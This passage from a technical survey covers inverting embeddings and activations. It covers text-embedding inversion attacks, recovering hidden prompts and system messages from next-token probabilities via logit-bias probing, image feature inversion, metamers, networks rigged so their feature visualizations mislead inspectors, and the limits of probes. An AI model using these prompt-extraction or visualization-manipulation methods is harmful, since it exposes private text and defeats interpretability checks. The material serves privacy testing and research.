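Some attacks do not query the victim's embedding model after training. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) trains a substitute for that model on a small set of leaked text and embedding pairs, then uses the substitute to create more training data for a decoder. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, report that this method scored 22 ROUGE-L on one set of OpenAI embeddings, compared with 14 for a decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*,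 reconstructs text from the vector without embedding intermediate guesses.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Best result above |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text (Morris and colleagues) | Millions of pairs, and queries | 92% exact, 32 tokens |
| ALGEN (Chen and colleagues) | Up to 1,000 pairs | ROUGE-L 46, T5 embeddings |
| *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* | A small set of pairs | ROUGE-L 22, OpenAI embeddings |
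| Zero2Text (Kim and colleagues) | Queries | ROUGE-L 26, OpenAI embeddings |

All the attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues compare need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The researchers list ALGEN as needing only leaked embeddings, but its map also requires the matching texts. An attacker with neither pairs nor model access would have to align two embedding spaces by their overall shape. Chen and colleagues note that researchers did this for individual word vectors in 2018.

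Keeping the embedding model's name secret may not help much. Raelijohn and colleagues show how a user of a search system can identify the model from a list of candidates if the documents are public. The attacker sends a query to the system, runs the same query with each candidate, and rules out every candidate that retrieves different documents. Unusual queries, such as random letters, can distinguish the candidates faster than ordinary questions.

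### Current commercial embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes tested Vec2Text on two commercial embedding models. They trained it separately for each of these models and for GTR-base, using 8.8 million web passages. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with at most five rounds of correction and without the more thorough search. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

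| Text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The 47.4 percent figure comes from prompts in a public dataset that contained words such as "symptom" or "doctor", so it doesn't mean that attackers can recover half of all medical records. Many of the prompts may have followed stock patterns that are easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes ran no test without the target embedding, so they can't tell how much of the text the decoder would have guessed without it. They also didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers.

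Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, and a different attack might rank the models differently, so the results don't establish that OpenAI's model is inherently less private than the others. OpenAI's embeddings also have the most numbers, 1,536 compared with 1,024 for Mistral and 768 for GTR-base, but the models differ in too many other ways to conclude that size explains the ranking. The low rate for GTR-base isn't a failed replication of the original 92 percent, since the texts, the training data and the number of rounds all differed.

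Longer texts remain difficult to recover. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang et al., 2026) tested Vec2Text on summaries of clinical trials that averaged 304 tokens. The best version, which had the advantage of a separate embedding for each section of the summary, reached a cosine similarity of 0.82. But when two medical experts saw each reconstruction next to a real summary, they mistook the reconstruction for the real one in only 1 of 50 pairs.

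Ondov and colleagues trained a larger language model to read the embeddings, and it reached 0.87 from a single embedding of the whole summary. They then had the model write summaries from the averaged embeddings of two real trials. These summaries fooled the experts in 44 percent of pairs, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The summaries described trials that never took place, so a reconstruction's plausibility isn't evidence that it is accurate.

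### Recovering a prompt from output probabilities

A language model's next-token probabilities also form a single vector that depends on the whole prompt. Many services put a hidden prompt before the user's text, and these probabilities could reveal it. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a decoder to reconstruct prompts of up to 64 tokens from one such vector. It exactly recovered 26.6 percent of prompts to Llama-2 7B and 23.4 percent of prompts to the chat version.

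Much of the information about the input is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Morris and colleagues replaced a word early in a text with a synonym and compared the model's probabilities at later positions. The overall prediction soon became almost the same as for the original text, but many of the small probabilities still differed.

Few services publish all these probabilities, but an attacker can sometimes work them out. Some services let users add a number, called a bias, to a token's score, so the attacker can increase the bias until that token becomes the most likely one. If the top token has a log probability of −0.5 and another needs a bias of 3.2 to overtake it, the other token's log probability is −0.5 − 3.2 = −3.7. Repeating this for tens of thousands of tokens takes many queries.

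*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that far fewer probabilities are enough, because they all depend only on the last hidden state. The model computes a score for each token as a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total. Suppose the state is (2, 1) and three tokens have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, and their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Dividing one probability by another cancels the total, so the natural logarithms of 0.665/0.090 and 0.245/0.090 are 2 and 1, the two numbers in the state.

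D + 1 suitably chosen probabilities are therefore enough to recover a hidden state of D numbers. An attacker who doesn't know the weights gets the state only up to a fixed linear map, but a decoder can learn to work with that. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277.

They used the savings to collect probabilities at several steps while the model wrote its reply. With one step, they recovered 24.3 percent of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, about the same as Morris and colleagues. With 16 steps they recovered 40.5 percent, and with 64 steps 51.1 percent. The 51.1 percent therefore measures recovery from 64 hidden states rather than a single vector, and replies tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. In one example, the decoder identified the word "afraid" in the prompt only when the reply reached "fear".

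The method was much less successful in other settings:

- On prompts from a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, it recovered 13.0 percent exactly, compared with 60.5 percent for requests to write code.
- On system messages, the hidden instructions that developers write for chatbots, token F1 was between 34 and 38. Further training on 50 examples of each kind raised it to between 44 and 51.
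- A decoder trained on Llama 2 7B had a token F1 of 38 on Mistral 7B, while an older method that uses only the text of the replies had 61.

An attacker can sometimes recover a prompt by asking the model to reveal it. For the version of Llama 2 without chat training, the best of 20 such requests recovered 36.5 percent of prompts exactly, more than the decoder did from a single set of probabilities. None of the requests recovered any prompt from the chat version.

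### Testing a particular collection of embeddings

1. Find out which model produced the embeddings and whether an attacker could query it. If it is a public or commercial model, assume that they can, and that they can create as many training pairs as they can afford.
2. Train the attack on texts of the same length, form and subject as the stored ones. A decoder trained on other texts can fail badly and make the collection look safer than it is.
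3. List the facts that have to stay secret, such as names, dates and doses, and count how many of them the attack recovers. Exact match and overlap scores can't replace this count.
4. Run the attack again with the embeddings shuffled, so that each text has the wrong one. Any facts that it still gets right are ones the decoder could guess without the embedding.
5. If the texts follow a known form, try every way of filling it in.

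The last check can succeed where Vec2Text fails. An attacker who knows everything on a 70-token form except a date of birth could embed the form with each of the 36,500 dates in a century, then pick the version whose embedding is closest to the stored vector. Those embeddings would cost about 26 cents at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote.

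## Reconstructing images from features and reading feature visualizations

Images are easier to search for than texts, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts and the gradient shows which changes bring the activation closer to its target. It is harder to tell whether the search has succeeded, because many images can fit the same activation. A reconstruction that looks like a photograph may contain details that the activation does not determine.

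*Feature inversion* and *feature visualization* produce pictures that are easy to confuse. In computer vision, activations are usually called features. Feature inversion searches for an image that matches a recorded activation, so the result can be compared with the original image. Feature visualization has no original, because it searches for an image that makes one unit respond as strongly as possible. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) treats both as searches for a natural-looking image whose activation has some chosen property.

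### The two objectives

Let Φ(x) be the activation of an image x, and let Φ₀ be the recorded activation. Inversion minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

The regularizer R, also called an image prior, is small for images that resemble photographs, and the number λ sets its weight. For a unit with activation f(x), visualization maximizes

f(x) − λR(x).

Both searches usually start from random noise and change the pixels step by step along the gradient.

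An image with two pixels, a and b, shows how much the reconstruction depends on the regularizer. Suppose the only unit computes a + b and the original is (5, 1), so the recorded activation is 6. Without a regularizer, each gradient step changes both pixels by the same amount, so a − b stays fixed. A search that starts at (4, 0) ends at (5, 1), one that starts at (0, 0) ends at (3, 3), and one that starts at (0, 4) ends at (1, 5). All three match the activation exactly. With R = a² + b² and a small λ, the regularizer makes every search end at almost exactly (3, 3), which is the wrong image. With λ = 1 the answer is (2, 2), which doesn't even match the activation. Visualizing the same unit, with pixel values limited to 10, gives (10, 10) regardless of the original.

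For real images, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) combined two regularizers. One keeps pixel values in a normal range, and the other, total variation, penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to avoid noise-like patterns in feature visualization. The first adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels. The second shifts, scales or rotates the image slightly before each step, which favors patterns that work in many positions.

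### What survives at each depth

In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 photographs. AlexNet is a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's activation and the recorded one, divided by the average distance between the activations of two photographs. With the regularizer weights they chose for each layer, the error was 10 percent at the first layer and 8.5 percent at the last. Yet the first-layer reconstructions were close copies of the photographs, while the last-layer ones resembled them only roughly. Inverting the last layers for a photograph of a flamingo gave several flamingos or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. A low error therefore shows that an image fits the activation, but not that it resembles the original. With a much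 weaker regularizer, the last-layer error fell to 5.3 percent, and the images barely looked like photographs.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a decoder for each layer of nearly the same network. Each decoder turns an activation into an image and is trained to minimize the squared difference between that image's pixels and the original's. The best possible output is therefore the average of all images that produce the activation, weighted by how common they are. For example, if the activation is the sum of two pixels, and half of the images with a sum of 6 are (5, 1) and half are (1, 5), the best output is (3, 3). With photographs, the average is blurry wherever the images differ.

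| Part of AlexNet | Optimization with a regularizer (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | Trained decoder (Dosovitskiy and Brox) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layers | Nearly exact copy | Very close to the original |
| Last convolutional layer | Recognizable but fuzzy | Close, without fine detail |
| First fully connected layer | Similar parts in a different arrangement | Right colors and rough positions, about twice the pixel error |
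| Class scores | Repeated parts at several positions and sizes | Blurry, with colors and rough positions |

The two methods give different results for color and position, which Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions lost in the top layers. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recolored a photograph of a red apple green and blue, their decoder recovered the color precisely, even from the 1,000 class scores. A decoder that relied on what apples usually look like wouldn't make one blue, so the color must have come from the activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimization may have missed it because the search stopped at an error of several percent and could miss anything that changes the activation by less than that.

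Deleting the five largest class scores hardly changed the reconstruction, so most of the information the decoder used was in the small scores. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that a language model's unlikely tokens carry much of the information about its prompt. Replacing every nonzero activation in the first fully connected layer with the same positive number also made hardly any difference, so the decoder needed almost nothing beyond which units were active to reconstruct the image.

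Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained the network and the decoder together to reproduce images, and could then reconstruct images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. That layer is large enough to encode the image, and the ordinary network loses detail there because it is trained only to predict labels.

### When the decoder supplies the details

A trained decoder can add information that the activation doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed a hand-designed description of edge directions from grayscale images and trained a decoder to produce color images from it. The decoder often gave grass, trees and sky the right colors, although its input contained no color. It sometimes left people gray or chose a wrong color. Their decoders still produced somewhat realistic images when given random numbers in place of a fully connected layer's activations.

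Suppose every two-pixel training image whose pixels sum to 6 is (5, 1). The decoder learns to return (5, 1) for any activation of 6, including one that came from (2, 4). A reader can't tell from the output which part the activation determined and which part came from the training images.

Generative decoders make the problem harder to notice, because they replace blur with invented detail. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) adapted a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They gave it the last activation map before pooling from one of three image classifiers, then ran 10,000 generated images through the same classifier to see how well the activations matched. They repeated the experiment with pooled activations, which keep one average per channel and discard all positions. This loses far more information than the two-unit pools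 that Bruna and colleagues inverted.

| Classifier | Cosine similarity, full map | Same top label, full map | Cosine similarity, pooled | Same top label, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% |

Neukirch and colleagues consider the two higher similarities very good, but a similarity of 0.6 corresponds to a 53-degree angle between the activations, so even these images match only partly. The images from pooled activations still had acceptable quality scores, although most got a different top label from the original.

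### Modern vision encoders

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, assume that an activation leaves some details of the image undetermined. Their method first predicts the average, in compressed form, of the images that fit the activation, and how the values vary around that average. A generative model then turns a random draw from this distribution into an image, so different draws give different images for the same activation. They tested the method on five recent networks using 4,474 photographs.

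More realistic images were less accurate pixel by pixel. For the ConvNeXt network, stopping after one step gave roughly the average of the possible originals, with a typical pixel error of about 8 percent of the brightness range. Running all 20 steps raised the error to about 9 percent but reduced FID from 51 to 4. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. The two-pixel case shows why. If the original is equally likely to be (5, 1) or (1, 5), the average (3, 3) always has a squared error of 8. Picking one at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 32 the other half, or 16 on average.

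Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's activations so heavily that much of the image was lost. The reconstructions still looked fairly realistic, with an FID of 10, because the generator filled the gaps with plausible content. But a score for whether a separate model found the same objects in the reconstructions as in the originals fell from 66 to 38 percent. The classifier's own accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so classification depended little on the missing details.

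An image can also resemble the original without producing the same activation. For the Swin network, the reconstructions' activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 to the recorded ones. Yet CLIP, a separate model that links images and text, gave the reconstruction and the original the same label in 81 percent of cases.

Decoders that produce blurry images are still useful for comparing encoders, the networks that turn images into activations for other systems. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for several encoders on 115,000 photographs. SigLIP learns only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 also learns tasks such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four resolutions. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute this to the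 extra tasks, but SigLIP2 also trained on text in more languages. They scored each reconstruction by comparing its embedding with the original image's, which can hide differences that the embedding model doesn't capture.

Both encoders turn each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which contains 768 color values, into 768 numbers, so a shortage of numbers can't explain what they lose. The activations retain color information. Allakhverdov and colleagues found a single orthogonal matrix (a combination of rotations and reflections) that, when applied to the activations, swaps red and blue in the reconstructions. The decoder had trained only on ordinary photographs, so the odd colors, like the blue apple, can't have come from its prior.

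A single vector for the whole image loses much more. In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), inverting the summary vector that the encoder DINOv2 computes for each image recovered a dog's texture but not its pose or position. The prior was an untrained network, whose structure favors natural-looking images, so no training photographs could supply the missing layout. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that inversions of CLIP with the same kind of prior often gave a single uniform color. Allakhverdov and colleagues' trained decoders reconstructed photographs from other versions of CLIP, so this failure doesn't show that CLIP discards the image.

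An untrained inverter is a useful control. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that sends activations backward through a vision transformer with small correction layers in between. On 185 photographs of pets, the outputs had a correlation of 0.217 with the originals when the correction layers were trained and 0.009 when they weren't. The outputs had nearly the same contrast in both cases, so visible structure alone wasn't evidence of recovery.

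### Metamers

In color vision, *metamers* are different mixtures of light that look identical to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks. These images produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at one stage of the network. To make them, the researchers started from noise and minimized the difference between the two sets of activations. They left out the regularizer because it would have hidden how little the matching images can resemble the photograph.

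An image counted as a metamer only if, on three measures, its activations matched the photograph's far better than the activations of two random photographs matched each other. The network also had to give it the same label as the photograph. An image that matches the photograph at one stage also matches it at all later stages, but can still differ at earlier ones.

Participants then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time. The experiments covered ten visual networks, with 22 participants for five and 21 for the other five. For every network, people recognized fewer metamers from deeper stages, and at the last stages they did little better than guessing. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech networks, for which participants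 chose among 793 words.

Adding a total variation regularizer made the metamers easier to recognize, and training the network on images altered to cause errors (adversarial training) helped more. Neither made late-stage metamers as recognizable as photographs. Other networks also usually failed to recognize these metamers, so much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

Metamers match the activations only approximately, so they are near-collisions, and they show that the lower Lipschitz bound is very small. Exact collisions also exist wherever a layer has fewer numbers than the image. AlexNet's input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers and its first fully connected layer has 4,096, so at any image, at least 150,491 independent directions of change leave that layer the same to first order. Neither these directions nor noise-like metamers show whether two photographs can share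 an activation.

Colliding inputs can also differ in meaningful ways. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, report that for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, one can alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the standard training loss, which rewards a correct label whichever clue the network uses. Once one clue is enough, training does little to make the network represent the others.

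*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that training a classifier to ignore all small changes can make this problem worse. The training teaches the network to ignore a small change even when it really turns one digit into another. This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made metamers more recognizable, because their metamers start from noise and can be any distance from the photograph, while Jacobsen looked for changes of meaning within a small distance.

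### Manipulated feature visualizations

A feature visualization usually activates its unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used this difference to build networks whose visualizations are unrelated to what their units detect in photographs.

Their first network contains a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a unit E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualization. Three more units compute

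B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)) and A = B + C,

where k is a large constant. Suppose D = 7, F = 3 and k = 100. For a photograph, B is 0 and C is 3, so A equals F. For a synthetic image, B is 7 and C is 0, so A equals D. Unit A therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Replacing D with a unit that responds to a fixed pattern made the visualization show the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated every unit in the last layer of a standard classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

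In the second network, Geirhos and colleagues added units that output zero on photographs and become active only at the much stronger responses that visualization produces, so the network needed no detector for synthetic images. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Someone who inspects the architecture could notice these extra units. Bareeva and colleagues showed that training the existing weights further can also replace a visualization, with little effect on the network's performance. Their method works because the search for a visualization passes through images unlike any photograph, where a unit's response can change without affecting normal use. They also proposed a simple defense and reported that it was effective.

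### What a maximum can guarantee

Visualizations can be unrepresentative even when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues studied the last-layer units of Inception-V1, each of which stands for one class. At every earlier layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's visualization with those produced by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that 1 matches photographs of the same class and 0 matches photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

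They conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The test does show that these visualizations activate the final unit through unusual activity in earlier layers. But it covers only the last-layer units of one network, and a visualization can still show the right object even if it activates the earlier layers unusually.

Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what even perfect visualizations can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and someone knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If they predict the midpoint for every other image, they will be wrong by at most half the range. No rule for reading visualizations can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same visualizations, and the rule's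 prediction for that unit is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No rule is even guaranteed to tell whether an image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

Different units can have identical visualizations. Suppose one unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b, where a and b are pixel values between 0 and 1. Both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are the same. But for the image (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Visualizations determine a unit exactly only in very simple cases, such as a linear function of a single number. If the activation can change only slowly between similar images, and we know how slowly, visualizations can at least show whether another image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

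This is a worst-case result about predicting every input from two images. It doesn't show that visualizations of trained networks are usually misleading. Researchers often use them only to suggest a hypothesis, which they then test on photographs. Bareeva and colleagues mention that this family of methods has helped find units linked to undesirable behavior and detect backdoors. Chris Olah and colleagues, whose 2017 article describes the standard method, wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about one, and advise combining it with other methods, including real images that activate the unit strongly. They add that even these images can mislead, because other researchers have manipulated them too.

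### Checking a reconstruction or a visualization

1. Set a tolerance before starting. For inversion, this is the largest difference in activation that the noise or rounding could cause. For visualization, it is the smallest response that counts as a success.
2. Repeat the search from at least ten random starting points, or draw ten samples from a generative decoder. Run every result through the network again and discard those outside the tolerance.
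3. Compare the remaining images feature by feature, such as object, position, color and any text.
4. Weaken the prior, strengthen it, and replace it with a different kind. For a trained decoder, also use different training images.
5. Test against real images. For inversion, change one detail in the original, record the new activation and check whether the reconstruction changes too. For visualization, measure the unit's response to new photographs with and without the pattern in the picture.

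If two inversions match the activation within the tolerance but differ in some detail, the activation doesn't determine that detail at that level of noise. This holds only for the images the search allowed. Results that miss the tolerance show only that the search failed. When all the solutions agree, the activation may determine the image, but the prior may also have forced the agreement, as it did with (3, 3).

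In feature visualization, by contrast, disagreement between searches can mean that a unit responds to more than one pattern. Suppose a unit computes |a − b| for pixel values a and b between 0 and 1. Some starting points lead to (1, 0) and others to (0, 1). Both pictures are correct, since both give the maximum response of 1. If one picture gives a much weaker response than the other, the search that produced it probably got stuck.

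Suppose ten inversions of a street photograph all match the recorded activation, and all show a red car, but with ten different license plates. The activation doesn't determine the plate number within the tolerance. It may not determine the color either, because the prior may favor red cars. To test this, one can change the car to purple in the photograph, record the new activation and invert it. If the reconstructed car is purple, the activation contains information about its color.

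## What uniqueness shows about what a model represents

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different last hidden states. They argue that these states therefore encode the full input, which makes them a sound basis for studying what a model represents. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property of the input, such as its language, from an activation. Nikolaou and colleagues add that if a probe fails, missing information isn't the reason.

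In exact arithmetic, the theorem implies that a failed probe doesn't show that an activation lacks information about the input. The same reasoning weakens the evidence from successful probes. If an activation determines the input, it determines every property of the input, because one can in principle recover the input and compute the property from it. This includes properties that are useless to a model, such as whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime. It also applies to an untrained transformer with random weights. A successful probe therefore can't show by itself that the model uses a property, or even that training made the property available.

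### A code that a lookup table can read and a linear probe can't

Suppose a model accepts only four words, and its first layer turns each into one number, h. The second layer computes (h − 2.5)².

| Word | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 2.25 |
| dogs | 2 | 0.25 |
| dog | 3 | 0.25 |
| cats | 4 | 2.25 |

The first layer is injective, so a lookup table with four entries can recover any property of the word from h. A linear probe can only compare h with a threshold. No threshold separates cats from dogs, because "cat" and "cats" are at opposite ends, or singular from plural, because the singular and plural words alternate. For both properties, the best threshold gets three of the four words right. A threshold of 2.5 separates "cat" and "dogs" from "dog" and "cats", but that distinction isn't useful.

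In the second layer, a threshold of 1 separates the animals perfectly. The layer makes the animal easy to read, although it adds no information about the word and loses whether it was plural.

A linear probe can fit even random labels if the hidden state has enough dimensions. With 768 dimensions, it can fit any yes-or-no labels on 769 prompts, unless the states happen to lie in a special arrangement. So only its accuracy on prompts it wasn't fitted to can be evidence of what the model represents.

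### Usable information and control tasks

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the decoder into account. An activation's *usable information* about a property is how much the activation reduces the uncertainty of the best predictor in a chosen family. If the four words are equally likely, a predictor that doesn't see the activation has 1 bit of uncertainty about the animal. A lookup table removes all of that uncertainty, so for lookup tables the usable information is 1 bit.

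If predictors can use only one threshold and must give one probability on each side, the best threshold separates "cat" from the other three words, which are left with 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty over all four words is then 0.69 bits, so the usable information is 0.31 bits. After the second layer, the usable information is 1 bit. A layer can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase ordinary mutual information.

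John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) designed *control tasks* to test whether a probe's success comes from the activation or from the probe's ability to memorize. They gave each word a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95 percent accuracy and random labels with 60 percent, its selectivity is 35 percentage points. A lookup table that covers every word scores 100 percent on both, so its selectivity is zero.

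Neither measure shows whether the model uses the property. Suppose one number in a hidden state encodes the animal and another encodes whether the word is plural, but later layers use only the first. A linear probe can detect perfectly whether the word is plural, yet changing the second number never affects the output. To test whether the model uses a property, one has to change the activation and observe what the model does.

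### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often test whether a network uses a piece of information by swapping parts of its activations between inputs. Suppose a network receives two bits, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 if they differ. Someone who thinks part of a layer stores *a* can run the network on (*a*, *b*) and replace that part with the same part from a run on (*a′*, *b′*). If they are right, the network should now give the answer for (*a′*, *b*). The percentage of swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

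Because a variable may be spread over many units, researchers first apply an invertible *alignment map*, which expresses the activation in new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates and map the result back. They usually train this map and restrict it to orthogonal matrices.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The swapped values must come from runs on real inputs, and the theorem assumes the following:

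- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output results from some activation.
- The network has enough units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, in the right order, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Injectivity matters in the two-bit network because, if a layer has a different activation for each of the four inputs, the alignment map can work like a lookup table. Let c be the correct answer for (a, b), and c′ the correct answer for (a′, b′).

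| Hypothesis | New coordinates | After the swap | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer stores a | (a, b) | (a′, b) | Answer for (a′, b) |
| The layer stores b | (b, a) | (b′, a) | Answer for (a, b′) |
| The layer has computed the answer | (c, a) | (c′, a) | c′ |

Each swapped pair corresponds to one of the four inputs, so the map can return that input's activation, and the rest of the network then computes the output for that input. All three hypotheses score 100 percent. The third does so even if the layer has only copied the two bits and the network computes the answer later.

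With more complicated algorithms, a swap can produce a combination of values that no input has. The map must then return an activation that leads to the predicted output, so in effect it carries out part of the algorithm. The assumption about outputs guarantees that such an activation exists.

Injectivity therefore also undermines the causal analyses that Nikolaou and colleagues hoped it would support.

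### What the alignment experiments found

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps. They first used a small three-layer network that takes two pairs of vectors and computes whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal vectors or both contain unequal ones. With orthogonal maps, two of the three algorithms they tested fit the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, but with flexible nonlinear maps, both fit nearly perfectly at every layer. This removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network computes the comparison. The most flexible maps exceeded 80 percent even on untrained networks.

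The third algorithm, which copies the first vector and uses it later, stayed near chance (50 percent) with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small, because the vector still seemed to be encoded in the layer. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy in matching the algorithm to untrained models of every size.

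The largest model began to solve the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm nearly perfectly from the start. Scores from orthogonal maps tracked the model's accuracy more closely and were nearly perfect only at the end of training. The untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Their high scores must come largely from what the map learned.

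### Remedies

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the model encodes the relevant variables linearly. This restriction also has risks. They cite studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn had replied to such findings that a linear representation can have several dimensions, as long as features combine by addition and scaling. Even the orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

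Without the restriction, researchers can report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map that fits fairly well and a complex one that fits perfectly. Researchers studying probes faced the same problem and didn't resolve it.

Testing on new cases is more informative. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the nonlinear maps scored poorly, so their earlier success depended on the particular names. Control tasks can help too, and Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied them to causal methods in 2024. Another check is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the match is just as good there, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

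### When an activation fits several inputs

If a layer isn't injective, different inputs can produce the same activation, so an explanation that names only one input can be too specific. In the example with four words, "dog" and "dogs" both produce a second-layer activation of 0.25, so the accurate description is "a word for dogs, singular or plural". Metamers show that the other inputs in a preimage may not look meaningful to people.

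For a single ReLU layer, each positive output gives an equation and each zero gives an inequality, and together these describe the preimage exactly. Suppose three units without biases compute x₁ + x₂, −x₁ and −x₂ before the ReLU. The input (3, 1) gives (4, 0, 0). Any input with this activation must satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 4, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, so the preimage is the line segment from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The smallest and largest values of a quantity on this segment show how tightly the activation constrains it.

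| Quantity | Smallest value | Largest value | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 4 | 4 | Exactly 4 |
| x₁ | 0 | 4 | Between 0 and 4 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −4 | 4 | Either number may be larger |

Linear programming finds these limits for any linear quantity, even with hundreds of inputs. For deep networks, one usually has to search for many inputs that match the activation and report what they have in common. This can overstate what the activation determines, because the search may miss matching inputs that don't share those features.

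With noise, even an injective layer leaves several possible inputs. Suppose the first-layer activations of the four words can be off by up to 0.6. An observed value of 2.5 fits both "dogs" and "dog", so we know the animal but not whether the word is singular or plural. An observed value of 1.5 fits both "cat" and "dogs", so we know neither. A report of a preimage should therefore state how much error it allows for.

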